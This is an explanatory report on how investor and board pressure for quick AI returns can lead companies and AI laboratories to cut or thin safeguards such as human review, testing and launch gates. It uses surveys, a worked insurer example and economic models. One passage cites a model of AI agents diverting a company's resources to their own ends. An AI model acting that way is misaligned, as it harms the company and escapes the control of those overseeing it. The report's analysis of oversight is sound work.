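# Pressure to demonstrate AI returns and which safeguards survive it

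## AI safeguards and the demand for quick returns

An AI safeguard is any step, rule, team or device meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. A hospital may have a doctor read a model's diagnosis before anyone acts on it. An AI laboratory may test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it. Safeguards cost money, and many also take time. In 2026 investors and boards were pressing companies to show what their spending on AI had earned. Under that pressure, companies may cut safeguards that slow output or delay a launch. This is an example of production pressure, the general term for pressure to deliver more or sooner that competes with safety for time and money.

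Suppose an insurer builds a model to rank claims for payment, and it is ready in March. Company rules bar any such system from going live until someone on staff can explain why it ranks one claim above another, and working that out takes until June. The insurer therefore pays for the system for three months without earning anything from it.

The insurer is made up, but such delays are common. In a survey of 600 chief information officers (the executives in charge of a company's technology), 85 percent said that their inability to explain AI outcomes had already delayed or stopped projects, according to ABA Journal's *Company execs who don’t deliver on AI may face job risks*. Many of those surveyed were also working to a deadline, with 71 percent expecting their company to cut or freeze the AI budget if they missed their objectives by the middle of 2026.

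### Kinds of safeguard, and how companies lose them

The insurer's rule is a check, a safeguard that examines an output, a change or a model before it takes effect. It is also a gate, because the system cannot launch until it passes.

Other safeguards apply at other stages of a system's life. In daily use, human review means that a person reads the code, letter or diagnosis a model has drafted. Specialist teams, such as an ethics or responsible-AI group, advise on products and must sometimes approve them before launch. AI laboratories test models before release and publish the results in a system card, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. Laboratories also make written commitments. The best known are frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a laboratory must have in place if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Developers also build safeguards into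 the product by training models to refuse certain requests and adding runtime filters, which screen inputs and outputs while the model is in use.

A company can lose any of these safeguards without abolishing it. Suppose the insurer's model now also drafts letters to customers, and a clerk reads each one before it goes out.

| Kind of loss | What happens to the clerk's review |
|---|---|
| Removal | The insurer sends the letters unread. |
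| Thinning | The clerk still signs off every letter, but has 20 seconds for each where there used to be three minutes. |
| Narrower scope | The clerk reads only letters about claims above $10,000. |
| Replacement by automation | A second model reads the letters in the clerk's place. |
| Loss of authority | The clerk reads every letter and may comment, but can no longer hold one back. |

Loss of authority is strictly a form of thinning, which covers any case where a check keeps its name but gets less time, depth or power. It deserves its own row because the checking can continue exactly as before without stopping anything. Some of these changes may be sensible. A narrower scope can focus the clerk's time where mistakes do the most harm, and a second model might catch errors that a tired clerk would miss. The insurer would have to count the errors that get through to tell whether a change was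 sensible.

Outsiders can see when a safeguard is removed, because a team or a step disappears. They are less likely to notice when one is thinned, because the paperwork stays the same, so the public record of lost safeguards probably overrepresents removals.

A company that lacks a safeguard in 2026 may never have had it, in which case pressure for returns cannot have removed it. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled over 3,400 professionals in those fields for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. Only 12 percent said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly. A quarter of organizations had no active AI policy.

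### Return on investment and the evaluation window

Return on investment (ROI) compares what a project brings in with what it costs, over a stated period:

ROI = (gain − cost) / cost

A result of 0.2, or 20 percent, means that the project earned back its cost and a fifth more. The result depends heavily on the stated period, so a board could judge the same project a failure after one year and a success after three. Suppose the insurer's model costs $1 million to install and $200,000 a year to run, and saves $500,000 in its first year and $1.2 million in each of the next two. After one year it has saved $0.5 million and cost $1.2 million, an ROI of about −58 percent. After three years it has saved $2.9 million and cost $1.6 million, an ROI of about +81 percent.

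A project's evaluation window is the period in which it must show a return. Much of the trouble described below occurs because the window ends before the gains arrive.

### What companies report

Few companies could show large returns by 2026. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), draws on a May and June survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations. Thirty-seven percent credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes). That share was unchanged from the year before, although the share scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38 to 44 percent. About 6 percent qualified as "high performers", who attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant.

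Yet 80 percent of the same respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. Both figures can be right, because when an employee finishes a report in half the time, the company profits only if it sells what the employee makes in the time saved or stops paying for that time. When asked to connect heavy AI use with useful new features for customers, Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May, "That link is not there yet" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*).

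In ISACA's poll, 22 percent of respondents said AI had met or exceeded their ROI expectations, 23 percent said it was too early to tell, 22 percent were unsure of the financial gains, and 20 percent reported limited returns so far. Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* gives a lower figure from a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 AI decision-makers, 13 percent of whom reported a positive effect on EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization).

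The gap between 13 and 37 percent means little because the samples, years and profit measures differ, and all these numbers are unaudited self-reports. The lack of change in McKinsey's results is more informative than their level, since the firm asked about the same thing two years in a row while adoption grew. The large number of people in ISACA's poll who did not know also matters, because an executive who cannot measure the gain from AI can still measure its cost, including the cost of checks.

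### From investors to teams

The demand for quick returns starts with investors. Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success*, based on the advisory firm's yearly survey of chief executives and investors, reports that 53 percent of investors expect a new AI initiative to show a positive ROI within six months. Only 16 percent of chief executives at large companies, those with revenue of $10 billion or more, expect the same. The survey ran from mid-October to mid-November 2025 and included about 400 institutional investors (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

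Among chief executives of mid-sized companies, 52 percent agreed with the investors in expecting a return within six months. The open disagreement between owners and managers is therefore in the largest firms. In mid-sized firms, the chief executive has often already accepted the investors' timetable, so any conflict is with the people lower down who have to deliver the return.

According to the consultancy BCG's 2026 survey, presented in *Building investor confidence in AI strategy*, investors still believe in AI's economic potential, but they worry about inflated market expectations and want proof that the investments pay off.

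Boards pass the demand for returns on to chief executives. The Harris Poll surveyed 900 chief executives for the software company Dataiku, according to the workplace news site Fair Play Talks. Sixty-two percent said their board was actively pressing them for measurable AI results. In the United States it was 72 percent, up from 61 percent a year earlier. Eighty percent believed their own job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategy failed.

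ABA Journal reported on a companion survey of CIOs by the same two firms. Seventy-four percent thought their jobs would be at risk without measurable gains. Ninety-five percent brief their boards on AI performance, nearly half of them every month. Monthly briefings favor work that shows results within a month, and the benefits of careful review seldom appear that quickly.

The employment-services company G-P surveyed 2,850 business leaders in six markets. Fair Play Talks reported that nearly 70 percent were ready to cut AI spending if projects missed their business goals that year, and that 73 percent said at least some AI investments had fallen short over the previous twelve months.

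Dataiku and G-P are vendors, so their surveys deserve less weight. Dataiku sells software for building and managing AI systems, so it gains when executives believe their careers depend on AI they can measure and explain. G-P sells services for hiring abroad, and its report emphasizes the human expertise that companies still need. Neither company has much reason to publish a finding that executives feel little pressure. But sources with different commercial interests also describe such pressure, including ISACA's Keith Bloomfield-DeWeese, who writes of "enormous pressure on organizations to show that AI is paying off".

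Evidence about employees below executive level comes mostly from reporting on single companies. Uber ranked its software engineers on leaderboards by how much they used AI tools. Meta made AI use a factor in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), and another company set a target of doubling output. Such measures reward activity. In the G-P survey, 88 percent of executives worried that employees were using AI to "perform productivity", as one might expect when employees are ranked by usage.

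Forrester asserts that "the pressure to go fast often trumps safeguards", but it gives no figure for how often, and the remark is best read as an analyst's impression. Some answers in the Dataiku survey suggest otherwise. Fifty-one percent of the chief executives had delayed AI initiatives because of regulatory uncertainty, and 51 percent still required human approval for business-critical decisions. Boards that ask for returns frequently ask for governance in the same meeting. The surveys establish that companies face a deadline to show returns and have a motive to cut safeguards, but none of them reports whether companies respond by doing so.

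### The productivity J-curve

Even a good AI project may look bad early on. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for cases where a new technology first lowers output per unit of input and later raises it above the starting level. The initial drop comes from reorganization, because a factory that adopts AI has to change its machines, routines and staffing, and pay for those changes before the benefits come.

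The most detailed evidence comes from American manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, combined two surveys that they ran with the US Census Bureau, covering 2017 and 2021, with performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. They measured the dip in three ways:

- They compared plants that used more AI with plants that used less, holding constant their size, industry, capital, management practices and other digital technology. A plant one standard deviation higher on the AI index was 1.33 percent less productive. (Productivity here is total factor productivity, which means output relative to labor, capital and other inputs together.)
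- Well-run plants may adopt AI sooner, and that would hide part of the loss. To get around this they used a survey question on barriers to AI. Some plant managers named a lack of AI expertise and some did not, and those who did not used more AI, for reasons that arguably have little to do with how well the plant runs. Comparing plants on this basis gave a loss of about 44 percent.
- They followed the same businesses from 2012 to 2017. More AI use went with a fall in performance of around 2 percent.

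The 44 percent figure applies to plants that adopted AI only because expertise happened to be available. These plants made up about 3 percent of the sample and were less digitized than average, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating the figure as typical. Early losses appear under all three methods, so their existence is well supported, but their size at an ordinary plant is much less certain.

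Later data show the climb. Firms that were using AI by 2017 and were still in the sample in 2021 had grown faster in employment, sales and output per worker. Counting only surviving firms makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out those that AI helped put out of business. The data also don't show when the curve turns upward. They predate generative AI and cover systems such as machine vision and predictive maintenance, which are more tightly bound to physical equipment than a chatbot is.

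The only evidence on newer systems comes from surveys, which suggest a similar delay. Most respondents to Deloitte's 2025 survey, *AI ROI*, reported reaching a satisfactory return on a typical AI use within two to four years, while companies usually expect a return on technology investments within seven to twelve months. Six percent reported payback in under a year. But nearly half of the decision-makers in Forrester's survey expected payback within a year, and 14 percent committed to a three-year horizon.

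A project that needs two to four years to show a return, with a dip at the start, goes before a board after six months or a year. The manager responsible cannot make the returns come sooner, but can lower this quarter's costs or raise this quarter's output. Cutting a review step that takes up staff hours does both.

The manufacturing study comes close to this. In plants at least 25 years old, AI adoption caused managers to drop structured management practices that had previously worked, especially reviews of key performance indicators by non-managerial employees and efforts to keep those employees aware of production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this accounts for roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants. These practices were ordinary checks on production, with no special connection to AI risk, and the data don't show why managers dropped them. Pressure from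 owners for quick returns may have played no part.

Not every project dips at first. In the same study, firms that pursued growth through new markets had smaller early losses, and younger plants fared better than old ones. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, describes a small eye-care practice that used AI for clinical notes and patient intake and cut its administrative overhead by 35 percent within 60 days. This is a consultant's account of one client, but it is easy to believe because narrow clerical tasks can pay back fast. Ryan Cox, Teneo's head of AI, says that the first returns came from easy efficiency gains like these and that rewiring core processes takes longer and carries more risk. A six-month window suits the eye-care practice, but it causes problems when a board applies it to a system that approves loans or writes production software.

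### The laboratories' version of the pressure

Companies that build AI face the same financial pressure on a larger scale. They pay for computing power to train a model before it earns anything, then pay again every time a customer uses it. Their investors have bought shares at prices based on an expectation of fast revenue growth.

The laboratories rely on firms that build data centers. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, capital spending by the five largest was on track to exceed $650 billion in 2026, and spending on this scale makes sense only if customers eventually see productivity gains. The laboratories' problem is therefore partly their customers' problem, because a laboratory loses revenue it had counted on when a company fails to find a return and rations its engineers' AI tools.

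The pressure for quick returns was visible in the autumn of 2026. *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, in The Information, reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, and other executives briefed major investors to "assuage concerns" after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) In a commentary, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) places OpenAI in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than the last one, a sign that earlier investors overpaid.

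Other figures are less reliable. *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that OpenAI lowered its proposed valuation to $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic's draft prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Net losses can include non-cash accounting charges, so without a breakdown this figure is a poor guide to what Anthropic spent on computing.

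For a laboratory, the evaluation window is the time until the next funding round, share sale or quarterly report. Like the insurer's claims model in April, a finished model in safety testing has cost money and isn't yet earning any, but the delayed revenue is larger and a bad release could do more harm. Investors also have reasons to fear such a release, and a laboratory preparing to go public has to persuade buyers of its shares that it can avoid one. The financial reports show that the laboratories had a motive to hurry, but contain no evidence that anyone shortened a test because of it.

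### What a company can do when returns disappoint

The simplest response is to wait for returns, and many companies have done so. *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 203 chief executives and other senior leaders by the research firm Gartner. Forty-four percent of chief executives struggled to demonstrate financial returns from AI to stakeholders, but they were still investing in it. In McKinsey's survey, 60 percent of respondents expected their organization to invest more in AI over the next year. Waiting works as long as boards remain patient, and the surveys of boards suggest they were becoming less patient.

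A company can also cancel a project. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects (those in which AI carries out multi-step tasks on its own) by the end of 2027, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. Gartner cited escalating costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The last reason suggests that trimming a project's controls may not save it. For the executive in charge, though, canceling means admitting failure, and most chief executives in the Dataiku survey believed they could lose their jobs over a failed AI strategy.

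The response that drew most attention in 2026 was to cap spending on AI use. Companies pay for most AI by the token, a unit of text about one word long or shorter, and in 2025 some had urged staff to use as many tokens as they could, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Constantin reported in *Tokenminimizing* (2026) that by June 2026 AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting use and Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard. The heaviest-spending firms were by then paying $7,500 per employee per month. Uber used up its annual AI budget within months and then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). But only about one in five respondents told McKinsey that operating costs had constrained their organization's use of AI.

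Lower token prices had not stopped AI bills from rising. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved from December 2024 to 2025 while consumption grew by 450 percent. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price would make the bill 2.75 times as large. Uber said in August that it had since lowered its cost per token through better engineering, while four times as many employees used the most advanced tools. Its technology chief did not say whether total use had gone up or down.

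Spending caps don't directly affect human checks, but they may affect automated ones. If a company has a second model review the code that the first one writes, the review also uses tokens, so an engineer close to the monthly limit has a reason to skip it.

Spending caps also require a way to stop AI use when costs exceed them. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* reports that if AI spending went over its approved limit, most companies could not halt use for at least several business days. Similarly, 56 percent of respondents to ISACA's poll did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Having someone with the authority to stop the system, and a way of doing it that people have tried before, would help in both cases. A finance department that insists on a quick way to stop the spending might therefore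 fund a safeguard that the security team could not get approved.

The remaining option is to cut the checks. In the G-P survey, 69 percent of executives said the time employees spent reviewing or updating AI-generated work had risen over the past year. Fair Play Talks writes of an "AI oversight tax", a term that presents review as a cost to reduce. Cutting checks is attractive because investors don't have to wait, executives don't have to admit failure, staff can keep using the tools they like, and the company doesn't have to announce it. Because the cuts can go unannounced, they are also hard to observe, so the evidence has to come from close studies of particular safeguards. Companies don't have to take this option, and some of the most successful have not. McKinsey's high performers report working on more AI risks than other respondents do.

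### Pressure for returns and rivalry between firms

Pressure for returns differs from the race that discussions of AI safety often blame for weakened safeguards, in which each firm hurries because the others do. Pressure for returns comes from investors who want a return on their money, so even a monopolist with impatient shareholders would feel it. Firms also face pressure from rivals, because they fear losing customers, staff or standing to them, and they could feel this even if their investors were endlessly patient.

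The spending caps of 2026 help to distinguish worry about returns from fear of falling behind. Uber and Meta rationed their engineers' best tools, which a company that feared only being overtaken would be unlikely to do. This suggests that among companies that use AI, the worry about returns had become strong enough to override the fear of falling behind. Fair Play Talks describes the same change among chief executives. For two years they had mainly feared falling behind competitors, but by 2026 many feared having to answer for an AI failure. The investors in BCG's survey also saw AI as a source of profit across most sectors, and not necessarily as what would decide which firms win.

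Competitive pressure and the demand for returns are much harder to separate at the laboratories. In June 2026, according to Landymore, OpenAI was reportedly considering price cuts to win customers from Anthropic and expected Anthropic to do the same. Cutting prices to compete also delays profit, which increases the demand for returns. If a laboratory in that position shortened its testing, its own managers might not be able to tell which pressure was responsible.

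Rivalry between laboratories and pressure for returns probably affect different safeguards. Rivalry pushes laboratories to release sooner, so it should most affect the steps between a finished model and its release, such as pre-release tests and launch gates. Pressure for returns also applies to running costs, so it should affect human review and specialist teams even when no launch is pending. This is a conjecture that can be tested against the record for each kind of safeguard. The remedies also differ. If every laboratory agreed to spend the same number of weeks on testing, none would lose ground to the others by being careful, but the agreement would not help an insurer whose board wants the claims model to pay for itself by December.

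## How a return calculation makes a useful check look wasteful

An insurer whose board wants the claims model to pay for itself by December will look for costs to cut, including the checks on the model. A manager can calculate the return on a check as on any other spending, and a calculation that includes all the costs and benefits is a good guide to which checks to keep. But a manager who answers for one unit's results over a few months has reason to leave out benefits that come too late or appear in someone else's budget.

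### When a check is worth keeping

A check is worth keeping if

p × s × L > k + d

Here p is the chance that an item contains a serious error, s is the share of those errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from one error that gets through. The cost of checking one item is k, and the cost of the delay is d. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents per item, and the right side is the cost of the check per item, including the delay.

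The rule is older than AI. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains a version that W. E. Deming, a leading writer on factory quality, proposed in 1986. A factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one. An American judge used much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) applies the rule to AI that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should review the AI's reading if the cost of review, plus the loss from errors the reviewer misses, is lower than the expected loss without review.

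The costs in the rule are much easier to measure than the benefits. The insurer knows what a clerk earns and how long a letter takes to read, so it knows k almost to the cent. It can only estimate p and L. Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of accepting a bad part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to put a number on.

### A worked example

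Suppose the insurer's model drafts 20,000 letters a month. A clerk checks each one in about three minutes, at a cost of $3. One draft in 100,000 contains an error that causes a loss of $800,000, such as a letter confirming that a factory has fire cover when it has none. The clerk catches 70 percent of these errors. The letters still go out the same day, so delay adds no cost.

The check is worth 1/100,000 × 0.7 × $800,000 = $5.60 a letter. It costs $3, so the insurer gains $2.60 on every letter the clerk reads, an ROI of 87 percent. Even if reading did delay the letters, the check would be worth keeping as long as the delay cost less than $2.60 a letter.

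Suppose the insurer drops the check for six months. It sends 120,000 letters unread and saves $360,000. Those letters contain 1.2 serious errors on average, of which the clerk would have caught 0.84. The expected extra loss is 0.84 × $800,000 = $672,000, so dropping the check costs the insurer a net $312,000 on average.

No insurer suffers 0.84 of an error, however. It suffers none, or one, or several. When rare events happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is exp(−m), where m is the average number. Here that is exp(−0.84), or about 43 percent. The odds depend heavily on how long anyone watches:

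| Time without the check | Saving | Expected extra loss | Chance of no extra loss | Chance that dropping the check comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $180,000 | $336,000 | 66% | 66% |
| 6 months | $360,000 | $672,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 year | $720,000 | $1,344,000 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 years | $1,440,000 | $2,688,000 | 3% | 15% |

The last two columns differ at two years because by then the insurer has saved enough to pay for one $800,000 error and still be ahead.

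Dropping the check is a bad decision in every row. But a manager who drops it and reports after three months will probably have a saving to show and no losses. If 100 insurers dropped the check for six months, about 43 would save $360,000 each at no apparent cost, and other companies might copy them. Together, the 100 insurers would save $36 million but lose about $67 million.

The example assumes that errors are independent, but a faulty model may make the same mistake in hundreds of letters. For the same average loss, this clustering makes quiet periods more likely and bad periods worse, so a short trial is even more misleading. The example also assumes that the clerk catches 70 percent of the errors. A clerk with too many letters to read may catch far fewer, which would make the check less valuable.

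### What a quiet period proves

Only a very long clean record would support the conclusion that the model makes fewer serious errors than anyone thought, but the manager might treat the first six months as a trial and draw that conclusion if no serious errors appear. With the insurer's figures, the check pays for itself unless serious errors are rarer than about one letter in 187,000 ($3 divided by 70 percent of $800,000).

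*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the standard rule: showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q audited drafts with no errors. To justify dropping the check, the insurer would need about 560,000 error-free letters, or 28 months of output. Six months of perfect audits would show only that the rate is probably below one in 40,000, and that limit is far too high. Once the insurer stops reading its letters, it is no longer auditing them and learns about an error only when someone complains.

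A manager who underestimates the error rate will also undervalue the check. If the insurer believes its model errs a tenth as often as it does, the check seems to be worth 56 cents instead of $5.60. Lijo tested the effect of understating the error rate on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was given the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was given a tenth of that rate, it finished faster, but it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. The experiment used a single AI model, so it is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but the logic applies to anyone who weighs the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error.

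### What the manager counts

So far the manager has been using the right rule and drawing the wrong lesson from a short record. Often the manager's rule is different as well:

p × s × L × w × u > k + d

The new terms are w, the share of the loss that becomes known during the evaluation window, and u, the share that the company charges to the manager's unit. Neither applies to the costs, since the unit pays the clerk every month.

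Suppose each error takes three months to surface. In a six-month window, the manager sees only the losses from letters sent in the first three months. The expected loss within the window is $336,000, against a saving of $360,000. Dropping the check now looks right even on average, and even when the unit is charged for the whole loss. Most investors in Teneo's survey also had a six-month window in mind.

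The unit may not bear the whole loss either. A claims department might pay for the clerk while the legal department pays the settlement and the company as a whole suffers the bad publicity. If every loss surfaces in time, the check is worth this much to the unit that pays for it:

| Share of the loss charged to the unit | Value of the check per letter | Gain or loss to the unit per letter |
|---|---|---|
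| 100% | $5.60 | +$2.60 |
| 75% | $4.20 | +$1.20 |
| 50% | $2.80 | −$0.20 |
| 25% | $1.40 | −$1.60 |
| 10% | $0.56 | −$2.44 |

The break-even share is about 54 percent. The two effects multiply, so if a unit bears 75 percent of the loss and half of that surfaces inside the window, the unit values the check at $2.10 and would drop it.

The same gap can exist between a company and its employees. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to AI and then choose how carefully to verify the result. Failure harms the worker and the institution to different degrees, so skipping verification can be best for the worker but bad for the institution, even if the worker understands the AI's reliability perfectly. In the model, a slight difference in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can be enough for the worker to go from verifying carefully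 to not verifying at all. If real workers behave like this, a company may get little warning before its checks stop working.

### Rewards for measured work

The problem goes beyond accounting because companies also reward people for what they can measure. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One finds and fixes two wrong figures in 34 minutes, while the other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Anyone who measures only throughput (the amount of work finished in a given time) would reward the second analyst.

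*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic model of this problem. An employer hires a worker who has several tasks and decides how much effort to give each. The employer benefits from the effort but sees only partly random signals of it, such as the number of letters finished. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals. The worker dislikes risk, so the employer must pay extra to compensate for a bonus that depends partly on luck.

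Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure the first but not the second. If it is best for the worker to do some of both, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the worker, as when both use the same hours. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator grows, and the bonus shrinks, when the worker is more averse to risk (r) or the signal is noisier (σ²).

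The top of the fraction is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus would crowd out. When the unmeasured work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative.

In the extreme case, an hour of effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to put no effort into the unmeasured one, which pays nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finished on time but not whether the builder paid attention to detail, which may be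 why such contracts seldom include a bonus for speed.

A clerk who earns a bonus for each letter cleared is in the same position as the builder. The insurer can count the letters but can't easily see how carefully the clerk read them. A bonus for speed would therefore lead the clerk to read less carefully, even though nobody had decided to weaken the check.

One remedy in the model is to weaken the reward for the measured task. Another is to give the work that is easy to measure to one person, with a strong bonus, and the work that is hard to measure to another, with a steadier wage. The insurer could pay one team for the number of letters it produces and have a different team, on fixed salaries, check them. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that some tasks can't be separated, because a worker can always trade care for speed within the same piece of work. Reading a letter is one such task.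 Separating the jobs also gives little protection if both teams report to a manager whose bonus depends on the cost per letter.

The model also suggests why companies write rigid rules. An employer that can't measure and reward good work directly can restrict what workers may do instead. For example, a company that can't offer a bonus for careful reading can forbid clerks to send any letter unread, though this rule can only guarantee that a clerk opened the letter.

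### Managers under pressure from the stock market

The multitask problem also applies to whole companies. Aghion and Stein (2008) use it to study firms that must choose between growth and profit margins while investors change their minds about which they value more. A company whose investors reward quarterly earnings has a reason to neglect work that those earnings don't measure.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that companies can have a reason to raise their profit by cutting something valuable even when intelligent investors see through it. In the paper's model, investors use current earnings to predict future ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by skipping an investment that would have paid off. Investors can't see this happening, but they know that managers have a reason to do it, so they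 mark down all reported earnings by the amount they expect managers to have added.

Investors are therefore right on average, and nobody gains from the deception. But a manager who behaved honestly would be worse off, because investors would mark down the honest figures too. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

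The size of the distortion depends on how much managers care about today's share price. In equilibrium, managers reject any hidden investment that returns less next year, per dollar spent now, than

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell at the current price, and α is the weight that investors give to current earnings when they predict future ones. If π is zero, managers accept anything that returns more than r, as they should. With a discount rate of 10 percent and α of one half, managers who expect to sell 5 percent of their shares would demand a return of about 45 percent, and those who expect to sell 12 percent would demand 100 percent. The second group would reject the clerk's check, which returns 87 percent, if the losses it prevents would otherwise have come a year later.

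Stein's model is about investments that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. A new factory appears in the accounts as an asset, so a company has less to gain from canceling it. But a reviewer's salary appears only as an expense, so cutting it looks like efficiency, and the accounts don't show the protection the company has lost.

Under the model, pressure on earnings should also be weaker at young companies, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." AI laboratories that lose money still face pressure, however, because a delayed release cuts the revenue growth that their investors are counting on.

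Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who thought that pressure from the stock market disciplines managers and makes them cut waste. A company's accounts alone can't settle the disagreement, because costs fall and margins rise whether it has cut waste or something valuable. Other evidence suggests that managers do give up long-term value. Graham et al. (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78 percent of their sample admitted doing so to smooth earnings.

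Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared workplace injury rates at American firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were higher at the firms that met or just beat forecasts, by roughly 12 percent according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Those firms also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which is consistent with managers cutting costs to reach a target.

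However, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. These firms also invested more in safety and were more likely to have safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. Both findings can be true, because a forecast just within reach tempts managers to cut corners, while steady outside attention makes doing so riskier. Stock-market pressure therefore seems most dangerous when investors watch the target closely but rarely look at the safeguards.

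### When outsiders bear the loss

The problems described so far hurt the company itself, which could solve them by calculating returns over a longer period or charging the full loss to the unit that caused it. It has less reason to act when the loss falls on outsiders.

Suppose most of the insurer's serious errors are letters that wrongly tell customers they have no cover. Each one costs customers an average of $500,000 and costs the insurer $300,000 in corrections and settlements. The total loss is still $800,000, so the check is still worth $5.60 a letter overall, but it is worth only $2.10 to the insurer. Even a patient company with perfect accounts would drop the check unless the law made the company pay for more of the harm.

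The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Investors don't necessarily correct this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert a company's resources to their own ends. In the model, each investor in AI allows for the risk of loss but treats its probability as fixed, and so ignores how the investment adds to the danger for everyone else.

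Competition can sometimes encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a laboratory that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. The laboratory may invest too little because the firms keep part of the benefit of a safer model. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, and its firms respond to the losses they bear themselves, through damaged reputation or fines. It doesn't cover catastrophes, where the gap between a company's loss and everyone else's would be widest.

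Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the incentive to skip checks to grow. Computing keeps making it cheaper to automate a task, but verifying the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They argue that it then becomes rational for each company to deploy unverified systems, while the risk builds up for everyone. Suppose the insurer used to pay an employee $20 to write a letter and a clerk $3 to check it. The check was 13 percent of the total cost. If a model writes the letter for 10 cents, the same check is 97 percent of the total. If the model errs as often as the employee did, the check prevents as much loss as before, but it is now the only large cost left to cut.

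### When dropping a check is right

Some checks cost more than they save, and the money spent on them might buy better protection elsewhere. Suppose the insurer adds a second clerk, who catches 70 percent of the errors the first one missed. This check is worth 1/100,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 × $800,000 = $1.68 a letter but costs $3, like the first, so the insurer should drop it. Two people who read the same letter in the same way tend to miss the same errors, which would make the second check worth even less.

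The insurer may also be checking more letters than it needs to. If 80 percent of the serious errors occur in the 10 percent of letters about large commercial claims, reading only those letters costs $6,000 a month and prevents $89,600 in expected losses. Reading the other 18,000 letters costs $54,000 and prevents only $22,400. Narrowing the check to the commercial letters would be sound management, even though it would look to an outsider like a 90 percent cut in human review.

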